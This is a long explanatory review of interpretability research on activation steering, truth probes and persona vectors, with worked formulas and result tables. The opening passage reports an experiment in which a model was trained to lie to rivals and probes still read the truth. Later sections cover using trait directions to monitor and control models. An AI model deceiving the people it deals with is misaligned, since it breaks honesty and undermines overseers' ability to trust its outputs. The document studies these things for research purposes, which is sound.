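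Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B until it lied to the rival every time. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random example with a true bit of 1 above a random example with a true bit of 0, so 0.5 is chance. On rival examples, a probe fitted on ally examples scored 0.006 at the final layer, an almost perfect reversal. A probe fitted on both kinds of example scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the information was still there. The second probe had about twice as much data, including labelled rival examples, so separating the two labels may not explain the whole improvement. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy.

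Fitting a new probe for each situation can make a model's representation of truth appear to reverse when it has not. Jayabahu used 14 prompts to instruct Llama-3.1-8B to deceive rivals. A single probe, fitted on another prompt and then kept fixed, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on rival examples, while probes fitted separately for each prompt scored between 0.080 and 1.000. For the prompt where the two kinds of probe differed most, both scored perfectly on ally examples.

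High accuracy on familiar text therefore doesn't show what a truth probe will measure in a new conversation. The fitting data should include cases where the truth differs from the answer the model is supposed to give, and cases where it differs from what the model's character would believe. Lampinen and colleagues' opposite-day examples included only the first kind. Someone who gives reversed answers on opposite day still knows the right ones, whereas the speaker in the chakra conversation seems to believe the false claims. This could explain why probes fitted on opposite-day examples still reversed in the chakra conversation. It doesn't explain why the readings barely changed when Llama played Darwin, and the two studies differ in their models, prompts and questions. Testing both kinds of role-play on one model with the same fixed probe would show whether a long conversation has an effect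 that a character description doesn't.

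## When does adding a direction steer a model, and when does it fail?

In the simplest kind of steering, called additive steering, a researcher replaces an activation vector h with

h + αv

where v is the steering vector and the number α sets its strength. The swaps of "Spanish" for "French" changed one concept in one prompt, but steering usually aims at a property of the whole response. For example, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, took the difference between a model's activations with and without an instruction. Adding it controlled the format and length of answers, and whether they included a particular word.

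### Layer, position and strength

Researchers also have to choose where to add the vector. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), Activation Addition takes the difference between two prompts' activations at one layer and adds it at a single token position. Contrastive Activation Addition averages this difference over many pairs of prompts, which makes v a difference of means. It then adds the average at every step as the model generates text. The layer is often near the middle of the model, such as layer 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

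The effect of a given strength α depends on the length of v. If v is the difference between the mean activations with and without the trait, a strength of 1 moves the average example without the trait exactly onto the average example with it. If v is instead scaled to unit length, a strength of 1 may have too small an effect to notice.

At the final layer, we can calculate the effect exactly if we leave out normalisation. Suppose v is a vector for favourable sentiment, and its dot product with u(great) − u(terrible) is 0.5. At α = 4, steering adds 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the log-odds of "great" against "terrible", which multiplies the odds by e² ≈ 7.4. If the two words were equally likely before, "great" now has 88% of their combined probability. If it had 1% before, it now has 7%. At α = 8, steering multiplies the original odds by about 55.

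Steering also changes the scores of all other words. The word whose unembedding vector has the largest dot product with v gains the most, so with a large enough α the model would repeat that word in every context.

### What the later layers do to the change

When we add v at an earlier layer, every later layer processes the altered vector. Even for a very small α, the effect varies from text to text because the Jacobian varies. Larger changes also push some neurons across their activation thresholds. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(w · h − 1), and w · v = 0.5. If w · h is 0.9 in one text, adding 4v raises the neuron's activation from 0 to 1.9. If w · h is −2 in another text, the activation stays at 0, so adding 4v has no effect through this neuron.

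Steering towards a trait can also weaken the model's representation of the topic, the grammar and the user's request, because most transformers rescale the residual stream before a layer reads it. Suppose the residual stream vector h has a length of 10 and v is a unit vector orthogonal to it. Adding 10v increases the length to 14.1, and rescaling then shrinks everything that was in h to 71% of its former size. Adding 20v shrinks it to 45%.

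### Which vectors steer best?

*AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark that compares ways of making a model's answers include a given concept. A judge model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer rated 1, 2 and 2 scores 1.5, while an answer with a zero on any rating scores 0, so a method can't do well by producing nonsense that contains the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training of the model's weights). Sparse autoencoder directions did worse than simple baselines.

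Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result partly reflects poorly chosen dictionary directions. They matched directions in Gemma 2 to the tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. If a direction was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball", it became the candidate for baseball. They then fixed its strength aᵢ at a constant c, which is the same as additive steering with a varying strength:

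h + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ

If the direction already has a strength of 30 and c is 200, this adds 170 times the direction. Jørgensen and Hansen tried values of c from 100 to 575 and chose one for each direction. They say *AxBench* used a single value for all directions. Their directions scored close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds small trainable matrices to the weights, but below prompting. However, they first filtered for directions with a clear effect on the output, then kept only the 50 best matches. Their result shows that some dictionary directions steer well, but not that one can find such a direction for any concept.

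A third option is to find v by gradient descent, adjusting only v and not the model's weights until the steered model gives the desired answers. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) introduced RePS, which trains v on preferences between answers. In four sizes of Gemma, RePS did better than training v only to predict example answers, and it reduced the gap with prompting.

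Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, compared several of these methods on ten concepts from *AxBench*. Their own method, SPLIT, trains v to favour answers with the concept but also to keep both kinds of answer likely, so that the model still writes sensible text. The table shows the overall scores out of 2:

| Method | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.50 | 0.47 |
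| Vector from difference of means | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Vector trained on example answers | 1.45 | 1.58 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Vector trained with SPLIT | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| LoRA trained with SPLIT | 1.64 | 1.64 |

A single trained vector did as well as LoRA here, although LoRA changes far more parameters. Steering with the difference of means barely changed the answers on a two-choice personality test: 53% and 55% matched the target, compared with 50% without steering. Trained vectors reached 88–99%.

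The weak results for differences of means therefore come from the estimator, the procedure for finding v, rather than the form of the intervention, since the trained vectors are also added at one layer. John Hewitt of Columbia University cites the comparison *Distinguishing Forms from Estimators* for the same conclusion, that vectors found by gradient descent steer better, preserve text quality and have fewer side effects.

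*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) helps separate the effect of optimisation from that of sparse features. The task was to write text for different levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks learning goals from remembering to creating. At the level "Understand", a difference of means scored 0.752, gradient-based optimisation scored 0.907, and optimisation over sparse features scored 0.950, so most of the improvement came from optimisation.

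This makes sense because a difference of means depends only on the activations at one layer, while gradient descent adjusts v according to its effect on the output and so takes the later layers into account.

### Why the same vector helps on one prompt and backfires on the next

The effect of steering can differ greatly between prompts, which average scores don't show. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured these differences in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about a model's attitudes and personality. In one set, the model chooses between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars in a week, and the target behaviour is to prefer the immediate reward.

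For each behaviour, they took 250 questions and stored Llama-2-7B-Chat's activations at layer 13, once with the answer that matched the behaviour and once with the other answer. They then added the difference between the two mean activations, at a strength of 1, and measured how the log-odds of the matching answer changed on 500 other questions. The average effect was positive, but the vector made the matching answer less likely for about a third of all questions, with a range of 3% to 50% depending on the behaviour.

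Two properties of the stored activations predicted which behaviours would respond reliably. The first was directional agreement, the average cosine between v and each pair's difference. Suppose a behaviour has only two pairs, with differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). Their mean is (1, 0), which has a cosine of 0.98 with each of them. If the differences were (1, 3) and (1, −3), the mean would be the same, but the cosines would be only 0.32. Adding the vector would then make only a small part of the change required for each example.

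The other predictor was how well the two groups separate when projected onto v. Braun and colleagues measured this with the discriminability index:

d′ = distance between the group means / standard deviation within the groups

If both groups are bell-shaped, about 2% of examples lie on the wrong side of the midpoint when d′ is 4, compared with about 31% when d′ is 1. Higher agreement and higher separation (d′) were each associated with larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Researchers can compute agreement and separation before steering.

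More data would not have solved the problem. Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reports that for most behaviours, a vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with one from 500 pairs. Different prompts didn't help much either. Adding instructions or worked examples to the training questions produced vectors whose cosines with one another ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet they steered about equally well on average. If these methods were all estimating one true direction for a behaviour, we would expect the vectors to be more alike.

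The prompt experiments also show that directional agreement is a limited predictor of how well steering works. Adding instructions made the individual differences agree much more closely, but did not clearly improve steering. A likely reason is that all the positive examples then share the same instruction and all the negative ones share the opposite one. The differences therefore all include the contrast between the instructions, even if the behaviour itself has no consistent direction.

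The thesis also found that a trained linear classifier could separate the two groups almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is little evidence that the model represents these behaviours along a direction that the difference of means misses, because the classifier was tested on the same 1,000 activation vectors it was trained on. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any 1,000 vectors into two groups, even if the labels are random.

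All of this evidence comes from one model, one steering method and two-choice questions. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. One of these methods adds a vector computed from worked examples of a task. The results varied widely between models, and steering did not improve performance in some models or made it worse.

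Questionnaires can also mislead researchers about what a vector does. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, compared nine ways of finding vectors in four models. They added the same vectors at the same strengths while a model answered questions about its attitude to risk and while it performed tasks that involved risk. The directions that affected what the models reported about themselves were largely separate from those that affected what they did.

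*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026) proposes a geometric explanation for why steering works on some prompts and not others. A concept has a central axis, which is the usual steering direction, but the proposal is that the model's response also depends on where the activation lies in a plane perpendicular to this axis, with some sectors of the plane sensitive to steering and others not. If so, a vector could have the right direction and still fail on some prompts. Braun and colleagues instead attribute such failures to the direction itself fitting some examples poorly.

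### How capability declines as the strength grows

A stronger push makes the trait more pronounced up to a point, but it also makes the text worse. Xu and colleagues measured the two effects separately, using pairs of answers to the same prompt. For a restaurant review, one answer might praise the food and the other criticise it. If P₊ and P₋ are the probabilities the model gives these answers, then

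preference = log (P₊ / P₋)
utility = log [(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Suppose steering changes P₊ from 0.3 to 0.6 and P₋ from 0.6 to 0.1. Preference rises from −0.69 to 1.79, while utility falls from 2.20 to 0.85 because the total probability of other answers rises from 0.1 to 0.3. For longer texts, utility is only a rough measure of capability, since a good restaurant review can take countless forms and the formula counts only two.

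Xu and colleagues then varied the steering strength in Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Preference at first rose in proportion to the strength, then rose more slowly, and finally levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as the strength became more positive or more negative. Scaling the weight changes from fine-tuning up or down produced curves of the same shape.

Their explanation is that training prepares the later layers only for activation vectors near a certain region, the manifold of activations that ordinary text produces. The further steering pushes an activation away from this region, the less reliably the later layers can process it. They describe this loss with a factor D that is 1 at its highest and falls towards zero:

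D(α) = [1 + (α − α₀)² / L]^(−p)
preference = (kα + c) × D(α) + b
utility = c′ × D(α) + b′

Here α₀ is the strength at which the steered activation is closest to the region, L and p determine how fast D falls, and the other letters are constants. k measures how well v lines up with the model's preference direction. Utility has no such term because Xu and colleagues assume that v is roughly orthogonal to the direction for utility.

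For example, let L = 100, p = ½, k = 0.5 and c′ = 3, with all other constants at zero:

| Strength α | D | Preference | Preference without the loss | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 1.9 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 3.5 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 10 | 1.3 |
| 40 | 0.24 | 4.9 | 20 | 0.7 |

Going from a strength of 20 to 40 hardly increases the preference but almost halves the utility.

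The formulas accounted for more than 95% of the variation in most of the measured curves, but this is weaker support for the explanation than it seems. D has separate constants for positive and negative strengths, so the preference formula has nine adjustable numbers and could fit many smooth curves. Normalisation alone would also produce a factor of the same form as D. The values of D in the table are the same as in the earlier example, where adding 10v to a vector of length 10 reduced everything else to 71%. Measuring how far steered activations lie from those of ordinary text would test the explanation more directly.

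One way to limit the damage is to steer only when the text calls for it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did this when it improved the mathematics of a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, by editing its weights. The small model tended to get stuck in loops. As ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, explains, the edit is equivalent to adding a fixed vector v with a strength that depends on the current activation x:

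change = (s · x) v

The edit leaves normal reasoning mostly unchanged if s · x is near zero during normal reasoning and large when the model repeats itself. GPT-6 Astra built v from short artificial texts with and without repetition, which worked substantially better than using the small model's own attempts at problems. Training the vector s improved the results further. Another approach is to move along the curve that the activations form, rather than off it in a straight line.

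### One direction, four tasks

The steering failures so far have been matters of degree, such as a vector that is too weak, too strong or right only on average. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), Hewitt reported two experiments in which the effect itself changed.

In the first experiment, gradient descent found a single direction that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One task was to write with negative sentiment. Training raised the probability of suitable responses and penalized changing the model's predictions too much.

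In the second experiment, two vectors each steered for their own task, but their sum steered for an unrelated third task. It is as if adding a vector for negative sentiment to one for short answers made the model write in rhyme. The two results conflict with Olah's tenets that a longer vector means a more intense feature and that adding vectors combines their features.

Adding a single direction v might change the top-scoring word more than once as the strength α increases, even if every word's score is a linear function of α. Suppose three words have scores of 6, 3 and −3, and their unembedding vectors have dot products of 0, 1 and 2 with v. After steering, the scores are 6, 3 + α and −3 + 2α. The first word has the highest score up to α = 3, the second between 3 and 6, and the third above 6. Something similar happened when Park and colleagues steered a model on the phrase "Long live the".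 The top word changed from "king" to "Queen" over a narrow range of strengths, and then to "queen".

Competition of this kind can't easily explain why one trait disappears when another appears if the two can occur together, as negative sentiment and brevity can. Later layers, however, can also respond to a limited range of strengths. If x is the projection onto v, three neurons can compute

ReLU(x − 1) − 2 × ReLU(x − 2) + ReLU(x − 3)

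which is positive only when x is between 1 and 3. With enough neurons, gradient descent may be able to find a direction along which several such ranges follow one another. Hewitt takes the experiments as evidence of highly nonlinear processing of this general kind. Plotting the log-odds for each task against the strength would help to show how much of the effect comes from competition between words and how much from nonlinear steps in the later layers.

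### Are optimised vectors unnatural?

One objection is that these vectors are artificial. Gradient descent can adjust thousands of numbers, and Hewitt's objective trained them to produce exactly this behaviour. The model's activations on ordinary text may never vary along the resulting direction, so it need not correspond to anything the model represents. A difference of means or a dictionary direction, by contrast, comes from the model's activations on real text. If the trained direction is arbitrary, testing the tenets on it would be unfair, because they are claims about features.

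Hewitt anticipates this objection and sees no reason to regard the other vectors as more natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd, and it's unclear what should count as a basic feature. Vectors found by gradient descent also steer better than these others. Hewitt asks anyone who considers the distinction essential to define naturalness formally and show that the definition excludes these counterexamples. He accepts that such a definition may exist.

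The point about better steering is the weakest part of this reply, because a vector can steer very effectively without being one the model uses on its own. But there is no agreed set of natural vectors to compare Hewitt's with, since the other vectors have problems too. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, differences of means for the same behaviour varied greatly with the prompts. In Shukla's tests, steering vectors rarely matched the dictionary directions for the intended concepts.

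A definition of a feature could start from the model's activations on ordinary text. It might count a direction as a feature only if activations on such text vary along it, this variation tracks some property of the text, and moving an activation along the direction within the usual range changes the model's output accordingly. Hewitt's direction might fail this test, for example if activations on ordinary text never reach some of the four strengths. If it passed, the counterexample would be much more serious.

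Hewitt's experiments count most strongly against the idea that any direction that steers for a trait is the model's feature for that trait. They don't contradict the converse claim that every feature has a direction, since sentiment could have its own direction even if other directions also change it. They don't affect the evidence from probes either. Hewitt agrees that some directions may be truly linear, which Smith calls the weak version of the hypothesis, but argues that linearity isn't reliable enough for safety work.

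Researchers trying to make simple addition work have also found evidence against it. Hewitt cites Hong and colleagues (2026) and van der Weij and colleagues (2024), who had difficulty steering for several concepts at once, although both groups found ways to improve the results. Someone who has tested a vector for negative sentiment at one strength therefore has to test it again before using it at another strength or with a second vector.

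## Does steering along a curve work better than steering in a straight line?

Adding a steering vector moves an activation in a straight line. If the values of a feature lie on a curve, the line leaves that curve, and later layers may receive activations that ordinary text never produces. Suppose the months lie on a circle of radius 1, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). Halfway from January to July, a path along the circle reaches April, while a straight path reaches (0, 0), the centre of the circle.

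Suppose each month's output score is 5 times the dot product of the activation with that month's position. At April's position, April has a probability of 45%, and March and May have 23% each. At the centre, every score is 0, so all twelve months are equally likely, at about 8% each. Along the straight line, January is the most likely month before the centre and July is the most likely after it, so the months in between are never the most likely.

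The problem is much smaller for values that are close together. The midpoint of the line between two neighbouring months is 0.97 from the centre, almost on the circle, compared with 0.71 for months three apart.

### From one weekday to another

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft and colleagues compared steering along a curve with steering in a straight line in Llama-3.1-8B, using questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer, kept the 64 directions of greatest variation, and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. They fitted a second curve to the model's output probabilities for the seven days and for all other tokens combined. This curve is also a loop that passes through the days in calendar order, because the model gives most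 of the remaining probability to the days next to its answer.

Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between the activations. For questions about people's ages, the correlations were 0.999 along the curve and 0.36 in a straight line.

The team then moved from one day's average activation to another's in 50 steps, either along the curve or in a straight line. At each step, they replaced the last token's activation in each of 16 prompts with the current point on the path. Along the curve, the probability shifted through the days in order. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, and near the middle unrelated tokens sometimes had more probability than any single day.

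To measure how unnatural an output p was, they found the closest point q on the output curve and computed

distance = −log (sum over i of √(pᵢqᵢ))

This is 0 if p lies on the curve, and about 0.35 if half the probability has leaked to unrelated tokens.

A reverse test started from the outputs. The team chose 20 points along the output curve and searched for a path of activations that would produce them. The search began from the straight line and had no information about the activation curve. The table shows the total distance over the 50 steps, then how closely the straight line and the path from the reverse test follow the activation curve (R², where 1 is a perfect match):

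| Task | Total distance, straight line | Total distance, curve | R², straight line | R², path found from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.77 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.24 | 0.47 |

The reverse test is good evidence that the curve matters to the output, although the R² doesn't measure departures from the curve outside the few dimensions the curve occupies. Layer 28 is also close to the output, and the changes were less smooth when Gupta and colleagues intervened at layer 2.

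A more serious weakness of the steering comparison is that Wurgaft and colleagues replaced the whole activation vector when steering in a straight line, but only its components in the 64 chosen directions when steering along the curve. Steering along the curve therefore kept the rest of what the model had computed from the prompt, and some of the straight line's poor results may come from erasing that information.

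*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) confined both paths to the same 64 directions, using the instruction-tuned version of the model, and the difference between them almost disappeared. On weekdays, the straight line scored 0.1014 and the curve 0.1011 (on a different scale from the table), but this result means little because even at the end of the path the target day was the top answer for only 29% of pairs. On months and ages, both paths always reached the target, and the straight line did slightly better.

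Both paths also start and end at the same two averages, so the curve can only do better at the points in between. Someone who just wants the model to answer "Friday" can insert the average for Friday directly. The route matters for reaching intermediate values or changing the output gradually.

Wurgaft and colleagues found the same contrast with two-dimensional features. They fitted a surface to a five-by-five grid in the task where a model learns a grid of unrelated words from a long random walk. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the row and kept the column, while steering in a straight line again produced jumps. They also tested a small network that predicts video frames of a car in a valley. Steering along the curve moved the car smoothly up the hill, while steering in a straight line blurred the car and then made it jump to its destination. The frames are the best evidence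 in this test, because the team calculated the "output" probabilities from distances between activations.

### Steering the mean of a bell curve

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a feature that varies continuously, unlike days of the week. They gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the distribution, so it had inferred the mean and standard deviation. As the mean varied from 300 to 700, with a standard deviation of 100, the activations traced a curve.

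The team fitted a linear probe with a separate weight vector for each of nine means (300, 350 and so on up to 700). It identified the right mean 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. Neighbouring means had similar weight vectors, and the team could estimate the vector for 350 from those for 300 and 400. But a probe that separated 300 from 350 was less accurate on pairs of higher means. The direction for the mean therefore turns gradually as the mean changes, so no single direction works across the whole range. The researchers call this family of directions a linear field probe.

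The cosines between these weight vectors are enough to place the nine means in the right order along a curve, even though the fitting treated the means as unrelated categories. This curve describes how to read the mean from the activations, and its shape can differ from the curve that the activations form.

Sarfati and colleagues steered activations for a mean of 300 in a straight line by adding half the difference between the average activations for means of 700 and 300. The output distribution then had a mean near 500, but it was much too wide. Steering along a curve fitted through the average activations kept the standard deviation close to 100.

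The straight line doesn't have to fail here. At the final layer, leaving out normalisation, the halfway activation gives each number x the average of its scores at the two ends. For two perfect bell curves, this average is, up to a constant,

−[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] / (4 × 100²) = −(x − 500)² / (2 × 100²) − 2

This is a perfect bell curve with a mean of 500 and the original standard deviation of 100, so the distortion must come from normalisation or from differences between the model's outputs and perfect bell curves. The model may give distant numbers more probability than a perfect bell curve would. If scores never fall more than 4 below the peak, the halfway score is (0 − 4)/2 = −2 at 300 and (−2 − 2)/2 = −2 at 500. This makes 300 and 500 equally likely, and the output is almost flat between 300 and 700.

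The model also produces wide outputs without steering. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the model's estimate of the mean adapted quickly, but its output stayed too wide for about 300 more numbers. So although the straight path leaves the curve of confident outputs, it may pass close to activations that occur when the model is unsure.

Steering with the probes worked less well. The difference between the weight vectors for 700 and 300 distorted the output too, and a path that combined all nine vectors kept the right width only for means between about 300 and 500. The team also tried to predict the activations for new combinations of mean and standard deviation by adding the shift for the mean to the shift for the standard deviation. The predictions were clearly wrong, so these two features don't simply add.

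### Finding a curve without knowing the order

To fit their curves, Wurgaft and colleagues had to know the correct answer to every question and whether the answers form a loop or a line. Nobody knows the equivalent for traits such as power-seeking or rudeness. The method in *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) needs only examples with the trait and examples without it, the same data used to compute a difference of means. It maps each activation to a new space of polynomial features, such as squares and products of the activation's coordinates. A circle satisfies a linear equation in these features, x₁² + x₂² = 1, so a straight step in the new space can correspond to a curved step among the activations. The method computes the difference of means in the new space, moves along it, converts the result approximately back to an activation, and restores the part of the activation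 that the conversion lost. The same step in the new space can therefore move different activations in different directions.

This takes more data. The team generated 8,000–10,000 conversations for each trait, where the standard datasets have 200–300 examples, and converting activations back and forth slows down text generation. The table shows the largest increase in the probability of the target answer on two-choice questions, in percentage points, and the increase in a judge model's score out of 100 for open-ended answers:

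| Trait | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Two-choice questions* | | | | |
| Power-seeking | 16 | 47 | 2.9 | 14.9 |
| Self-awareness | 14 | 24 | 0.6 | 25.4 |
| Accepting correction | 21 | 17 | 2.1 | 93.4 |
| Wealth-seeking | 15 | 28 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| *Open-ended answers* | | | | |
| Humour | 54.9 | 28.2 | 85 | 75 |
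| Rudeness | 85.7 | 26.1 | 61 | 100 |
| Excitement | 41.4 | 37.9 | 90 | 90 |
| Sadness | 15.4 | 19.5 | 85 | 100 |

Curveball did better than straight-line steering in seven of the eight two-choice comparisons but only three of the eight open-ended ones. In Llama, the average increase for open-ended traits was 49 points with straight-line steering and 28 with Curveball. In Phi, it was 80 points with straight-line steering and 91 with Curveball.

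Raval and colleagues attribute the gains to curvature. In a test with artificial data on spheres, the two methods worked about equally well when the curvature was low, and Curveball was clearly better when it was high. The evidence that real activations are strongly curved is weaker. They use a second network to compress and reconstruct the activations, then divide path lengths among the reconstructed activations by straight-line distances in the compressed space. If the network tripled every distance during reconstruction, this ratio would be 3 even if the activations were completely flat.

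The label-free method of Oozeer and colleagues is for a different kind of task. It needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven weekday tokens, and the model's output probabilities on about 1,000 prompts, but not the correct answers or their order. From these it learns a Riemannian metric, a rule for the length of a tiny step that can vary with position and direction. Steps that change the output a lot count as long, and steps that don't change it count as almost free. To learn this rule, a small encoder network maps activations to points whose distances match the differences between the model's outputs. A search then looks for the path that minimises

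total length = sum over steps of √(|JΔ|² + ε|Δ|²)

Here Δ is one step, J is the encoder's Jacobian at that point, and ε is a small constant.

On weekdays, the resulting path produced outputs 12 times closer to natural ones than the better of the other two paths did. On months, its outputs were 2.4 times closer, but on letters and ages they were less natural. The method ended with more probability on the target in all four tasks, for example 20% against 5% on weekdays and 79% against 14% on ages.

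This comparison is also uneven because the new method replaced all 4,096 dimensions of the activation, while steering along the other two paths replaced only 64. When Oozeer and colleagues confined their method to 64 dimensions, none of the 22 versions they tried on weekdays and months steered the model better than the straight line. The search also starts from a straight line through the full space, and they haven't yet tested how well that line steers. The improvement could therefore come from replacing more of the activation rather than from the path.

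### Blending personalities

In *PersonaManifold*, Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) report the most encouraging results for open-ended behaviour. They gave three models with 7–8 billion parameters about 2,000 descriptions of characters, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict, and averaged the activations for each character over 40 questions. To blend two characters, they found the shortest chain of similar characters between them and smoothed it into a curve.

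Steering along the curve worked better in all three models for the quarter of pairs whose curved distance was largest relative to the straight distance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity between a blended character's answers rose from 0.58 with the straight line to 0.72 with the curve, and the share of steps in which personality scores moved towards the target rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Rotating one vector into the other, which avoids the shortening at the midpoint, gave only 0.60 and 0.55, so the route itself seems to matter. Human raters scored the naturalness of the dialogues at an average of 3.82 out of 5 for the curve and 3.41 for the straight line.

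However, similar answers don't show that the model is playing the intended blend. The curve passes close to real characters, so the model may be consistently playing one of those. The tests also cover only the path between two characters, while people mostly use steering to strengthen or weaken one trait. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal, flattery and persuasion among the behaviours that still need testing.

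The two paths did about equally well for the quarter of pairs with the smallest ratio of curved to straight distance. Xu and colleagues recommend the curve when the ratio is above 1.2, which includes about 60% of random pairs. On a circle, such points would be at least 118 degrees apart. But their ratio doesn't measure curvature alone, because a path that moves between scattered characters is longer than a straight line even in a flat space, and their curved distance also counts steps in unusual directions as longer. A more direct check is to steer partway with an ordinary vector and compare the output with what the model writes when prompted for the intermediate value. If the two are similar, there is little reason to fit a curve.

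## What else can be monitored or controlled through feature directions?

Steering is usually used to change a single reply. Researchers also use feature directions to monitor a model's character during training and long conversations, and to screen user requests. Monitoring only requires the feature to be readable, meaning that the direction tracks the feature on the texts being monitored, whether or not the model uses that direction. An intervention works only if the model uses the direction, because it has to change what later layers compute.

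### Vectors for character traits

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as evil, impoliteness and sycophancy (agreeing with users even when they are wrong). The method needs no labelled texts, because the model writes the examples itself. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, applied it to OLMo-3-7B in four steps:

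1. They combined 20 questions with five versions of an instruction to show the trait, which gave 100 answers. They also collected answers under an instruction to suppress it.
2. A second model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence, and they kept only the answers that passed on both.
3. They averaged the activation vectors at one layer over the tokens of the remaining answers, separately for the two groups.
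4. They subtracted the average without the trait from the average with it.

The result is a difference of means. The second step matters because a model told to be evil may refuse, and its refusals would otherwise count as examples of evil. The base model doesn't reliably follow instructions, so the team described a character called Alex and asked what Alex would do in a situation such as finding a neighbour's lost wallet.

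Projections onto the vector can show whether fine-tuning has changed a model's character. Suppose a model's answers have an average projection of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the average is 2.2 after fine-tuning, the model has moved two standard deviations towards the trait. The accuracy of these measurements depends on the trait. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reused vectors for seven traits to study models that give advice. It found that the impoliteness direction ranked a contemptuous answer above one without contempt 98% of the time. The reversed sycophancy direction should pick out answers that push back against the user, but it ranked them correctly only 57% of the time, where chance is 50%.

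The same projections can be used to screen data before training. A sensible method is to compare each answer in the data with the model's own answer to the same question. If the question asks for a villain's speech, both answers may lie far along the evil direction, and training on the example would change little. But if the question is about a lost wallet and only the answer in the data lies far along that direction, the example may teach the trait. Screening requires more than being able to read the trait from activations, because a high projection also has to predict what training on the example will do.

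Chen and colleagues also proposed preventative steering, which adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and leaves it out afterwards. Suppose a projection of 4 onto the trait's direction v would best fit the fine-tuning data, but the model's projection is 1. Ordinary training would change the weights to add the missing 3. If a researcher adds 3v throughout training, the projection is already 4, which leaves little error along v for gradient descent to correct. When the researcher stops adding the vector, the projection returns to about 1.

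This works only if adding 3v changes the output in much the same way as the trait would. Otherwise the error remains, and training still builds the trait into the weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a simpler alternative, subtracting the vector after fine-tuning. That is ordinary additive steering, so it can damage the text in the same ways, and it has to be applied to every reply.

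Persona vectors appear early in training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted them from 17 checkpoints of OLMo-3 and found that the vectors could steer the model after 0.22% of pretraining. The effect of the evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, while the humour vector barely worked even at the end. Vectors from the earliest usable checkpoints had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions, but they could also steer the finished chat model.

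If only the part along the final direction mattered, an early vector of the same length would have about 30% of the final vector's effect. Consistent with this, Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that later vectors steered the chat model more strongly. They conclude that chat training keeps existing directions instead of building new ones. But Hewitt's experiments show that a vector can steer well without being the model's own representation of the trait.

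### Holding a model near its usual character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction that measures how close a chat model is to its default character, a helpful assistant. They had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from "consultant" to "ghost", with 1,200 answers for each role. The direction along which the roles varied most ran from fantastical characters to professional ones such as reviewers, and the default assistant was close to the professional end. They define the Assistant Axis as the average activation for the default assistant minus the average for all fully played roles.

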